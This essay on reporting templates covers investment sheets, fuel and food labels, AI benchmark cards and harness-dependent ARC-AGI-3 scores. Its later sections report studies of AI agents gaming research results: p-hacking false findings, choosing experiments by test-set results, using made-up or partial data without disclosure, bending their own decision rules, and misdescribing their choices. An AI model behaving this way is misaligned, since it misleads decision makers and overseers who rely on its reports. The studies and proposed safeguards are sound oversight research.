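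Neither paper resolves the worry about template authors, because both assume that the rules serve the decision maker. That assumption fails if Tool B's maker writes the form. It can also fail, more mildly, if a well-meaning author misjudges how people will read the result.

### Required formats that misled readers

Since January 2018, sellers of many investment products in the European Union have had to give ordinary investors a short information sheet with scenarios for future performance. Most of the early scenarios relied on returns from roughly the previous five years, when markets had risen strongly. For a fund that had grown by 12% a year with a fairly low annual volatility of 10%, a simplified version of the calculation would show €10,000 growing to a little over €17,000 after five years in the "moderate" scenario. Even the "unfavorable" scenario would show about €13,000.

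Within weeks, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority warned that the scenarios for some products might be too optimistic and mislead consumers. It let firms add an explanation, but they still had to publish the figures. The Association of Investment Companies, a trade body whose members had to produce the sheets, published a critique called *Burn before reading*. The EU changed the method from January 2023. For most funds, the scenarios now show the worst, median and best results over periods as long as the recommended holding period, using at least ten years of history. Britain, which had left the EU, replaced the numerical scenarios with a written description. The EU's new method is better because ten years are more likely to include a bad spell, but the results still depend on which years are included.

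The fuel economy label on American cars had a subtler fault. Miles per gallon correctly shows which of two cars uses less fuel, but it gives a poor idea of how much less. Replacing a car that gets 10 miles per gallon with one that gets 20 cuts fuel use from 10 gallons per 100 miles to 5. Going from 25 to 50 cuts it only from 4 gallons to 2, but looks like the larger improvement because it adds 25 miles per gallon instead of 10.

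A fixed template can mislead through the unit it uses. In one experiment in *The MPG Illusion* (Larrick and Soll, 2008), people decided which vehicles in a town's fleet to replace. About a quarter chose the option that saved more fuel when they saw miles per gallon, compared with nearly two thirds when they saw gallons per 100 miles. US fuel economy labels have shown both measures since the 2013 model year, with miles per gallon still in much larger type. Drivers in most of Europe already had the more useful type of measure, litres per 100 kilometres.

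Since 2006, US food labels have had to list trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. As with saturated fat, a product with less than 0.5 g per serving must show "0 g". Someone who eats four servings with 0.49 g each takes in almost 2 g, while the labels add up to zero. That is close to the daily limit the American Heart Association recommended when the rule took effect.

Consumer groups and researchers complained about the rounding rule. In *Prevalence of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in US Packaged Foods*, Clapp, Curtis and colleagues (2014) found that 9% of 4,340 top-selling products contained these oils, then the main artificial source of trans fat, and that 84% of those products listed 0 g of trans fat. Shoppers could find the oil in the ingredients list, but only if they knew to look there. The FDA kept the rounding rule but decided in 2015 that the oils were no longer generally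 recognized as safe, and food makers had to stop most uses of them from 2018. The trans fat line on the label now misleads people less because foods contain less trans fat.

The officials who designed these formats had no product to sell, so keeping presenters off the committee would not have prevented the mistakes. Testing the fuel label on readers might have revealed its flaw, as Larrick and Soll's experiment did. For the investment sheet, the officials needed instead to fill it in with data from an unusually good period and check whether the result was believable. Anyone could have tested the food label by working out what it would show for a serving with 0.49 g.

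### Templates for AI model evaluations

AI developers usually report how well a model does on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They choose the benchmarks and the format, so a reader comparing two models faces many of the same problems as the hospital. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short form for these results, based on a review of 68 papers about evaluation reporting. The form lists the kinds of input and output tested, the languages tested, the capability and safety results, and any outside risk assessments. For each result, it gives the benchmark, the metric and whether the model received worked examples or other help in the prompt.

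The example cards, drawn from existing documentation, make some gaps easy to see. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base lists 11 capability results, six without a metric, and its safety section contains only "N.A". The card for OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct has nine capability results, one safety score and no outside risk assessment. A reader can't tell from "N.A" whether the developer never ran a safety test or ran one and kept the result private. Separate entries for "not run", "run but not reported" and "not applicable" would fix that.

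Dhar and colleagues' form has no compulsory list of benchmarks because they don't want to require evaluations that use too much computing power. This is reasonable for small developers, but it leaves them free to choose which results to show. In the five-metric model, the form improves the description of each metric without fixing which ones appear. A short compulsory core, with room for optional results below it, would address this with a modest extra burden.

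*Evaluation Cards*, a larger project with a similar name that Dhar also co-wrote, fills in most of its template automatically from existing databases. It does this because researchers have proposed many forms for developers to complete by hand, and few have caught on. The template's fields come from a preregistered review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

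| What the team checked | What it found |
|---|---|
| Settings that someone would need to rerun a test | At least one missing for 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Limit on the length of the model's output | Missing for 95.6% |
| Temperature | Missing for 93.9% |
| Documentation of each benchmark | Median of 10.7% complete |
| Link to a preregistration | Never filled in |
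| Who reported the result | Only one party for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs |

Developers documented their own tests especially badly. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. When several organizations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold does not account for random variation, which may explain some of those differences.

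These figures measure what the databases contain, so they may exaggerate how much developers have left unpublished. If a developer gave the temperature in a paper that the system didn't process, it would still count as missing. The documentation figure is particularly sensitive to this because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record in the database that supplies most of the documentation. The median score of 10.7%, or three of the 28 fields, may belong to a benchmark without such a record.

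The template also prevents some misleading shorthand. For instance, readers can trace a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to the MATH-500 problem set, a category within it and an accuracy score. These details show what the benchmark score measures, just as a stated denominator shows which cases a miss rate covers.

*Evaluation Cards* shows readers a plain-language summary by default, and specialists can switch to a detailed view. The summary gives each benchmark one "main caveat", so a person or program chooses which weakness a busy official will see. Interviewees generally liked the system, but the team has not yet systematically tested how well people use it. The project gives no grades and makes no field compulsory, which makes it easier to adopt, but a developer loses little by leaving a field empty if nearly everyone else does too.

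### Why the test setup needs its own field

Evaluators test an AI model through a surrounding program called a harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the harness determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests. The example cards from Dhar and colleagues have a column for prompting but none for the harness, and on some tests leaving it out can change which model looks best.

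ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100.00% in its *Results* table. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives 70.3% for the same model on the standard setup. The two scores come from setups that differ in memory. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The adapted one, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

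| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra leads on the adapted setup and Fable on the standard one. Fable's standard score is slightly uncertain because *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts it at 79%, but the ranking is the same either way. ARC Prize's results table doesn't label the setup for Fable's 97.7%, which is presumably the adapted one because the figure is far above its standard score.

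That results table lists ARC-AGI-3 scores from two different setups in one column and has no column for the setup. GPT-5.6 has 7.78% with the standard setup and GPT-6 has 99.95% with the adapted setup, which looks like a gain of 92 percentage points within two months. With the standard setup for both, the gain is about 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but a reader of the single column would attribute the other 37 points to the model too.

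ARC Prize disclosed the difference elsewhere. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores at six levels of reasoning effort and says the leaderboard will label the setup. The detailed table also shows that a template needs a separate field for effort. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one. The headline figures, 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one, are each the best of the six levels but come from different levels. At maximum effort, the adapted score was 98.6%.

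ARC Prize argues that the two setups measure different things. The standard setup compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapted one measures how well a model works with the memory features its developer designed for it. A company choosing a product may care more about the adapted score, because it will probably use those features.

But the template author also chose the standard setup, and an identical setup can still suit some models better than others. OpenAI objected to the setup in July 2026, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of retaining the model's reasoning and condensing old context. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had connected to the model through an older interface that lacked some features.

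A template can't settle which setup is fairest, but it can keep results from different setups separate. It should require everyone to report a score on one named setup, put results from any other setup in a separate column, and state what memory and tools the model had and what effort level it used. If the presenter tried several settings, the template should require every score, or at least the number of settings tried.

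### Building the form for alert tools

Suppose a health ministry wants a form that every maker of alert tools must complete. The makers shouldn't write it or vote on it, because they already know which denominators suit their products. They also know things the ministry doesn't, such as why a tool might return no score, so they should be able to comment in public. The ministry can publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting each suggestion. It could also follow Kasy and Spiess and let each maker propose tests before the trial, in addition to the compulsory ones.

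The form should require absolute and relative figures side by side. CONSORT recommends this for yes-or-no primary outcomes, and it matters just as much for AI benchmarks. If a model's accuracy rises from 98% to 99%, its developer can accurately report either a gain of one percentage point or a halving of errors. The absolute unit should match the decision being made. A driver trying to save fuel needs to know the gallons used, and a hospital trying to protect patients needs to know how many patients are missed per 1,000 assigned cases.

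Before using the form, the ministry should invent some bad tools and fill it in for each one as favorably as the rules allow. Suppose the draft has three rows, and 40 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate.

| Invented tool | Missed patients per 1,000 assigned | Cases without a score | False alarms per 1,000 assigned | What the draft form needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines nearly all the hard cases | 36 | 500 | 20 | Nothing; the first two rows expose it |
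| Raises an alert for every patient | 0 | 0 | 960 | Nothing; the false alarms expose it |
| Raises its alerts one minute before the patient collapses | 0 | 0 | 20 | A minimum warning time |
| Raises an alert only after a nurse has called for help | 0 | 0 | 20 | A rule that counts only alerts raised before staff act |

The last two tools would look excellent on the draft form but be nearly useless on a ward. People who enjoy finding loopholes would be good at designing such tools, and the ministry could pay them for each bad tool that the form accepts. It should also test the form on good tools, since the form might wrongly reject them. For example, a rule requiring six hours' warning might reject a tool that reliably gives two.

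The next step is to test the form on the people who will use it, as the designers of the drug facts box did. The ministry could randomly give hospital managers one of two versions, ask which tool they would buy, and count how many choose the better one. If 58% choose correctly with one version and 70% with the other, the test would need about 250 managers per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The managers should get only as much time as they would normally spend, because a form that works for a statistician with an hour may fail for a manager with five minutes. Dhar and colleagues also recommend usability studies with the intended readers.

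Some faults will appear only after the form is in use, so the ministry should announce the dates of future revisions with the first version. Without a schedule, a known fault can last for years. The EU's original investment scenarios stayed in force for five years after the British regulator warned about them. If the ministry could revise the form whenever it liked, a maker with poor results could lobby for a new denominator. Revisions should apply only to trials that start later, and reports should keep the old rows for one more cycle so that readers can compare results over time.

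How often a template needs revising depends on how quickly its metrics stop separating good products from bad ones. Hospital wards change slowly, so a review every three years might be enough. AI benchmarks can go out of date within months. In ARC Prize's results table, the six highest scores on ARC-AGI-3 all lie between 96% and 100%, so the test now barely separates the leading models on the adapted setup, though it still separates them on the standard one. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch a successor in early 2027. A template for AI evaluations might need a review every quarter, and every report should name the version it follows.

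## What AI agents do when they choose what to report

An AI agent can now do a presenter's whole job, from reading the data to running the analysis and writing the report. Suppose Tool B's maker gave an agent the records of all 2,000 cases and asked it to write to the hospital. The agent could favor Tool B in the analysis, by dividing misses by scored cases. It could run the planned analysis correctly, get an upper limit of 1.3 percentage points, and still conclude that Tool B had passed. Or it could admit that Tool B failed but call the result "highly encouraging". Researchers have tested agents for all three behaviors, and an agent that avoids one can still show another.

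### Choosing the analysis

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated 100 trials of an invented employment program that had no effect. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, measured after 6 and 12 months. The researchers gave the data to four agents, told them that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" for its next study, and invited them to explore.

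Four AI agents often led their reports with a statistically significant finding, and every such finding was false. GPT-6-Luna did this 98% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 54%.

The instructions all but encouraged a search, so these rates don't measure how often an agent would mislead someone who asked a precise question. A person with the same instructions would probably search too. Running one test for each combination of outcome and date would take 18 tests, and if they were independent, at least one would be significant about 60% of the time. Luna's rate was 98%, so it must also have searched through subgroups or different versions of the analysis. It did much the same with real data. When Gunsilius and colleagues took three published economics studies and replaced the real treatment with one that could have had no effect, Luna reported a significant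 result in 97% of 102 datasets.

Blunter pressure can have less effect. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which Claude Code and Codex, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, analyzed four political science datasets whose published results were null or nearly null. According to Balani and Panda's summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary instructions and refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. But this restraint depended on how the user framed the request. When it failed, results were most inflated in the studies whose designs left the most choices open, which is a good reason to write a precise plan even for an agent that usually behaves well.

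Good behavior on one dataset also doesn't reliably predict good behavior on the next. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the data from a famous 1994 study by Card and Krueger, on how a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage affected employment in fast-food restaurants, and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with it in 97% of its runs. In one, it explained that picking the smallest p-value from about 30 would overstate the evidence. The same model had led with a false finding in 74 of the 100 simulated trials. It sometimes recognized the Card and Krueger data, but it declined just as often when the researchers disguised the source.

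### Replaying the agent

A reader who sees only the reported analysis can't tell how much the agent's choice depended on the result. There is no way to find out with a human presenter, because nobody can wipe a researcher's memory and have them start again with different data. An agent can be reset, and Gunsilius and colleagues make use of this.

An agent that chooses which analysis to report after seeing the results can raise the false-positive rate. Suppose an agent chooses between two analyses when there is no real effect, and reports the first with a probability of one minus that analysis's p-value. It will almost always report the first analysis when that p-value is near 0 and almost never when it is near 1. In 20,000 such datasets, the first analysis would have a p-value of 0.05 or less in 1,000. Those p-values average 0.025, so the agent would report about 975 of them. It would report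 the first analysis 10,000 times in total, so 9.75% of those reports would be false positives, compared with 5% if the agent had chosen the analysis in advance.

In this example, the correct p-value is 2p − p², which turns a reported 0.05 into 0.0975. Nobody knows the equivalent formula for a real agent, so the replay method estimates it by experiment:

1. The agent analyzes the full dataset, reports a p-value and saves a program that repeats only the analysis it chose.
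2. The researchers draw random subsamples of the data and run the saved program on each. They sort the subsamples into a favorable group, where the p-value is at least as small as the reported one, and an unfavorable group, where it is larger.
3. They reset the agent, give it one of these subsamples with the original instructions, and record whether it chooses the same analysis. They repeat this many times for each group.
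4. They adjust the reported p-value using the two rates.

The corrected p-value is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b), where p is the reported p-value and a and b are the shares of favorable and unfavorable subsamples on which the agent chooses the same analysis again. When a and b are equal, the result didn't influence the choice and p stays the same.

On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna reported that the increase had raised employment, with a p-value of 0.025. When replayed on subsamples, it chose the same analysis on 12.6% of the favorable ones and 7.2% of the unfavorable ones, so the corrected p-value is about 0.043. Because the number of replays was limited, the corrected value could be as high as 0.052.

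In another test, the researchers told the agent exactly how to choose, so they could compare the replay estimate with the right answer. The agent could choose from 108 analyses of whether immigration goes with lower support for welfare. It reported the same analysis of the full data, with the same p-value, under each of three instructions.

| Instruction to the agent | Reported p-value | Correct p-value | Replay estimate |
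|---|---|---|---|
| Report one named analysis, whatever it shows | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Report whichever analysis has the most negative result | 0.026 | 0.038 | 0.035 |
| Report the named analysis if it is negative and significant; otherwise report the most negative alternative | 0.026 | 0.350 | 0.366 |

A reader would have seen the same results in all three cases. But under the last instruction, the agent would almost never have reported the named analysis unless it was significant, so its significance is almost no evidence of anything. This is why a reader needs to know what the presenter would have done with different data.

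In the simulated trials, the correction reduced Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%, but it required 640 replays for each dataset and made real effects harder to find. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave the invented program a moderate true effect on employment, a test fixed in advance detected it 79% of the time, while the replay test, with 240 replays, detected it 49% of the time. With a larger effect, the rates were 99% and 88%. A presenter who can name the outcome beforehand gets a more sensitive test and needs no replays.

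The method depends on an assumption the researchers call "trust your agent". The saved program must run the analysis the agent describes, the agent must describe that analysis faithfully, and somebody must judge correctly whether two descriptions match. In most of the experiments, the replayed agent made that judgment. If it wrongly declared matches on unfavorable subsamples, b would be too high and the correction too small. For the minimum-wage data, the researchers had a stronger model compare the descriptions instead. They also assume that the user doesn't revise the instructions after seeing results, but a maker eager to sell Tool B might well do so.

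An agent can describe an analysis accurately more easily than it can explain why it chose it, and the method needs only the description. In a study of immigration and welfare attitudes, the agent Luna tried six outcomes and logged that this was a "breadth check" and not driven by results. It then picked the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate". On replay, it chose that analysis on 15.8% of favorable subsamples and 6.4% of unfavorable ones, so its claim not to be driven by results was wrong. The p-value rose from 0.012 to 0.030, which is still significant at the 5% level.

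### What the finished paper leaves out

AI scientist systems go further than coding agents and carry out a research project from the first idea to a written paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two of these systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, an invented pattern-recognition task. They tested whether the systems choose which experiment to pursue by looking at results on the test set, the data that researchers hold back to measure a finished model. Choosing this way inflates the reported performance, much as p-hacking does.

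For each of 20 projects, Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments and ranked them by performance on the training and validation data, which researchers may use for choosing. In one version, the test results followed the same ranking. In the other, they reversed the test results and changed nothing else. A system that ignored test results would have made the same choices in both versions.

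| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

Both systems clearly used the test results, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. Real experiments seldom have test results that contradict everything else, so we can't use the table to estimate how exaggerated a typical paper from these systems is.

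In another experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, so no method should have scored much above 80% or 70%, respectively, on the test data. In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. It had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own in those runs, and did not always mention this in the finished papers.

Some reporting choices depended on the order of the metrics in the instructions, not on which results looked better. Agent Laboratory was given two equally valid metrics. When the instructions listed one first, it reported only that metric in all 20 runs, but when they listed the other first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The order of fields in a template is therefore likely to affect what an agent reports.

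To see whether a reviewer could catch such flaws, Luo and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit 200 examples for each of four flaws. Half the examples contained the flaw, which the researchers had planted in some of them. The model was right 51% of the time, about chance, when given only the paper, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. For selection by test results, its accuracy was 54% with the paper alone and 70% with the logs and code.

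Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code with every paper that an AI system produces. This is good advice, and it makes use of a record of every abandoned attempt, which human researchers rarely provide. But the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of sound examples. If 10 papers in 100 had a particular flaw, it would correctly flag about 8 of those 10 and wrongly flag 27 of the other 90.

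### Drawing the conclusion

Logs and code can show where an estimate came from without showing whether the conclusion follows from it. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested estimates and conclusions separately. They asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The agents used survey data that 73 teams of human researchers had already analyzed. In each run, the agent wrote a plan, analyzed the data and wrote a conclusion.

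Each agent did this 20 times with neutral instructions. In another 20 runs, the researchers told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fit the hypothesis.

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, told to favor the hypothesis | Codex, neutral | Codex, told to favor the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates significantly in the hypothesis's direction | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
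| Runs that concluded in favor of the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates barely changed, and the difference could easily be chance, but its conclusions reversed. Someone who checked only the numbers would have found little wrong. Claude Code was following instructions, so the person who gave them bears much of the blame, but a reader who saw only the conclusion would not know about the instructions.

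Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal to missing decision rules. The number of Claude Code's plans without one rose from 9 under neutral instructions to 12, and at least 10 of those 12 runs supported the hypothesis, compared with 2 of the 9. But their counts suggest that the increase in plans without a rule explains only a small part of the change. In all, 18 runs supported the hypothesis, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have supported it. Under neutral instructions, none of the 11 runs with a rule did.

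In some runs, the agent got around its own rules or standards. In one, it saw the results and then added a rule that counted how many estimates pointed in the right direction. In another, it skipped the test its main analysis called for and used a looser count. In a third, it raised the p-value threshold to 0.10. Only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, down from 10 under neutral instructions.

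A written rule offers little protection if the agent that wrote it also decides whether to apply it. It is more useful when readers can apply it themselves. The hospital would need only to compare the upper limit of 1.3 points with the margin of 0.5 to see that Tool B had failed, whatever the agent concluded.

Codex changed much less, and with 20 runs per condition, its move from three to five could easily be chance. The study covers one question and two agents, so we can't tell which behavior is more typical. Human conclusions don't closely follow estimates either. Among the 73 teams, the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in what they concluded. However, nobody told those teams to favor the hypothesis, so we don't know whether they would have resisted such an instruction better than Claude Code did.

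### Choosing the words

Balani and Panda gave a language model a finished summary of results and asked what it showed, so the model could not choose the analysis. The summary described a real effect, a confounded result (where something else explained the apparent effect), a well-powered null result, or an underpowered null result from a study too small to settle the question. The accompanying instruction was either neutral or a request for honesty, for the strongest positive case, or for brutal criticism. The researchers collected 30 responses for each combination of summary and instruction, or 480 in total.

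A second language model judged whether each response had a factual error and whether its tone was more positive or negative than the results warranted. Each cell in the table gives the share of responses with a factual error, then the share with a shifted tone.

| Results | Neutral | Honest | Strongest positive case | Brutal criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% | 3% / 47% | 97% / 100% |
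| Confounded | 0% / 7% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 13% | 0% / 83% |
| Well-powered null | 0% / 0% | 0% / 7% | 0% / 90% | 7% / 100% |
| Underpowered null | 3% / 3% | 13% / 7% | 100% / 97% | 70% / 100% |

The tone shifted in about 41% of all responses and the facts in about 18%. Three of the 16 combinations account for 80 of the 88 factual errors. When the model was asked to be brutally critical of a real effect, its responses usually concluded that the effect was doubtful. When it was asked for the strongest positive case for the underpowered study, most responses correctly declined to claim an effect, but then treated the result as convincing evidence of no effect, which a study that small can't provide. This second error is unlikely to please a user who asked for a positive case.

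The judge's labels are not entirely consistent. Balani and Panda define a tone shift as one that leaves the substantive conclusion correct, yet the judge often labeled the same response as both a tone shift and a factual error. The clearest evidence of tone shifts therefore comes from the combinations with few or no factual errors. When asked for the strongest positive case about a well-powered null result, the model got the facts right every time but still shifted its tone in 90% of responses, which fact-checking would not catch.

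Where an agent puts its caveats can matter as much as its tone. Gunsilius and colleagues examined the first 800 characters of each report that led with a false finding in their simulated trials. Many agents had corrected for the number of tests they ran, but they seldom included the corrected p-value in that opening.

| Agent | Applied its own correction | Gave the corrected p-value in the opening | Gave no concrete reason for doubt in the opening | Said in the opening that the finding failed |
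|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 58% | 7% | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100% | 25% | 70% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 7% | 31% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 10% | 35% | 54% |

These percentages cover only reports that led with a significant finding. Across all usable reports, about 83% of Luna's, 62% of Sol's, 23% of Sonnet's and 19% of Opus's presented a false finding in the opening without giving a concrete reason there to doubt it. The two Claude models look much better on this measure than on the share of false findings because their openings often included a warning that the finding would not hold up. GPT-6.1-Sol judged the reports, including its own, and did not count the label "exploratory" alone as a reason for doubt.

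The agents' corrections were also unreliable, because each agent counted whichever tests it ran. An agent that corrects for its own search therefore still chooses a number that determines whether its finding remains significant. On the minimum-wage data, Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the replay method put it at 0.053. Across subsamples of the same data, Sol's count ranged from 6 to 194.

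### How quickly the findings date

All of these results come from particular models. Luo and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, and Alizadeh and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which both have successors. Balani and Panda don't name the model they tested, so a reader can't tell whether a newer one has replaced it.

Miao and colleagues (2026) gave agents personas with strong views for or against immigration. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment, 22 of 37 analyses with Claude Sonnet 4.6 still produced a significant result that matched the persona, but none did with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. Gunsilius and colleagues also cite Queen and Zou (2026), who found that most findings about language models disappear or shrink within 15 months of publication.

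The newer agents resisted personas but were still not reliable presenters, since Luna reported a false finding in 97 of 99 usable simulated trials. The replay method measures whichever agent wrote the report, so there is no need to assume that it behaves like earlier ones. But the method works only while the developer still offers that model. Luo and colleagues had to replace a component of The AI Scientist v2 before testing it, because Anthropic had retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

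## Binding an AI agent to a predeclared template

When Claude Code reversed its conclusions while its estimates barely changed, the same agent had written the decision rule, applied it and described the result. It is safer to divide these jobs, so that the agent still proposes analyses and comments on them, but people and ordinary software make the choices that could favor the presenter. Several research teams built partial versions of this arrangement in 2026.

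### The arrangement, step by step

Suppose the hospital lets Tool B's maker report the trial through an AI agent, but keeps the data itself and sets the terms.

| Step | What happens in the trial | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone other than the agent writes the template | The hospital asks for misses among all assigned cases, with absolute and relative differences and a 95% interval | "40% fewer misses" or "14% lower miss rate" as the main result; "5% more misses" without the one extra patient per 1,000 |
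| 2. The agent proposes a plan without seeing outcomes | It fills in what the template leaves open, such as the statistical test | Picking the test that happens to favor Tool B |
| 3. The hospital seals the plan | It timestamps the plan's hash | Changing the margin from 0.5 to 1.5 points afterwards |
| 4. Fixed code computes every number | The hospital's script counts 21 and 20 misses | "12 of 1,000", which leaves out nine patients |
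| 5. The decision rule gives the conclusion | The script compares 1.3 with 0.5 and prints "Keep Tool A" | "Tool B passed" |
| 6. The form marks the agent's own text | Comments go in a box below the result, labeled as the maker's | Passing off "highly encouraging" as the trial's conclusion |
| 7. The system logs and keeps every run | The log includes the run that used scored cases | Presenting the 14% figure as the only analysis anyone tried |
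| 8. A separate checker compares plan, log and report | The checker finds "14% lower" in the title | An unplanned figure without a label |

The template largely determines which rate the reader sees. If the hospital's form specified misses per scored case, the later steps would compute the 14% figure as specified and report it. Tool B would still fail the decision rule, because the upper limit would be about 1.0 percentage points, but the hospital would be looking at the wrong rate.

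Hiding only the outcomes may not be enough. An agent that can't see which patients deteriorated might still see that Tool B returned no score for 300 cases, which would give the tool's maker a reason to prefer analyzing only scored cases. The hospital could show the agent only the column names and a few invented rows until the plan is sealed.

### Taking the verdict away from the agent

*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain-imaging system that covers most of these steps. A language model turns a research question into a machine-readable plan. For the question of whether Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus, the plan names the groups, the measurement, the expected direction, the variables to adjust for, and separate datasets for the first test and the replication. The software hashes the plan before reading any outcome data. Scripts then compute the results, and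 five fixed checks, called gates, determine whether the agent may report the claim as supported.

| Gate | A claim about a single measure passes if |
|---|---|
| Search history | It stays significant after correction for the number of tests declared, logged or actually run, whichever is largest |
| Confounds | The analysis adjusts for any recorded difference in site, scanner, field strength or software that goes along with the groups |
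| Power | The planned sample has at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect |
| Stability | At least 60% of the alternative analyses listed in advance agree |
| Replication | The effect has the same direction, with a p-value below 0.05, in every replication dataset |

Before seeing results, the researcher chooses how strict a standard to apply. The Screen standard uses only the first two gates, Replicate adds replication, and Full requires all five. The language model receives the results only to write a summary, and the software discards any number in the summary that differs from the record.

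Wei and colleagues tested the gates on 150 claims with a deliberate flaw, such as comparing patients scanned mostly at one site with healthy people scanned mostly at another. They also used 46 claims they had checked against published studies.

| Method | Flawed claims accepted (of 150) | Claims the literature supports, accepted (of 31) | Claims it doesn't support, accepted (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
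| Fixed rule from an earlier system | 38% | 65% | 40% |
| Single language model as judge | 29% | 55% | 20% |
| p-value below 0.05 in every dataset | 28% | 52% | 13% |
| Panel of three language model critics | 23% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM, Screen | 3% | 61% | 40% |
| CONFIRM, Replicate | 1% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM, Full | 0% | 48% | 13% |

The Full standard did no better than the panel of critics on the published claims. It did better only on the flawed claims, and nearly all of that advantage comes from one flaw. Mismatched scanning sites account for 97% of the flawed claims that the panel accepted, even though the critics had been given the figures linking site to group. When Wei and colleagues removed the confound gate, the Full standard accepted 24 percentage points more of the flawed claims. Removing the correction for multiple tests changed nothing, because other gates rejected the same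 claims. The test is therefore good evidence that language models overlook a confound even when they are given the figures that show it, and weaker evidence about p-hacking. Wei and colleagues also designed both the flaws and the gates.

Strict gates can also withhold true claims. On a larger set that included patterns across the whole brain, the Full standard withheld 59% of the 51 claims that the literature supports. Of the withheld claims, 87% failed to replicate in the second dataset, so they may be real effects that the data were too weak to show, or published findings that don't hold up. Wei and colleagues used held-out data to retest 65 claims that had passed all five gates, and only 16 passed again. Another 22 failed only because the new sample was too small for the power gate.

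### Seals and checkers in practice

A system can let users lock their analysis plans in advance, yet they may rarely do so. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, which also works on brain imaging. Before an analysis, a "commitment card" fixes the question, the permitted alternatives and the criteria for success and failure, and a hash makes later edits detectable. Afterwards, a "claim card" records which checks the claim passed and failed, and gives it one of six labels, from accepted to rejected.

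Only one of the six cases that Chen and colleagues list had a fully sealed card, and no language model drove that analysis. Three cases from outside collaborators had no sealed card, though the collaborators had written their hypotheses in their own protocols. In the other two, the researchers searched first and then froze follow-up analyses.

One of the unsealed cases shows how fixed code can either prevent an error or repeat it. The collaborators expected schizophrenia to affect connections between groups of brain regions more than connections within them. After a server fault, a general-purpose coding agent took over and counted every p-value below 0.05 as support, even when the effect was the opposite of the one predicted, so almost all the comparisons seemed to support the hypothesis. The automated review missed the mistake, and a person found it by reading the code and the results.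 With correct scoring, 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis, and all 12 used the same two of the four connectivity methods.

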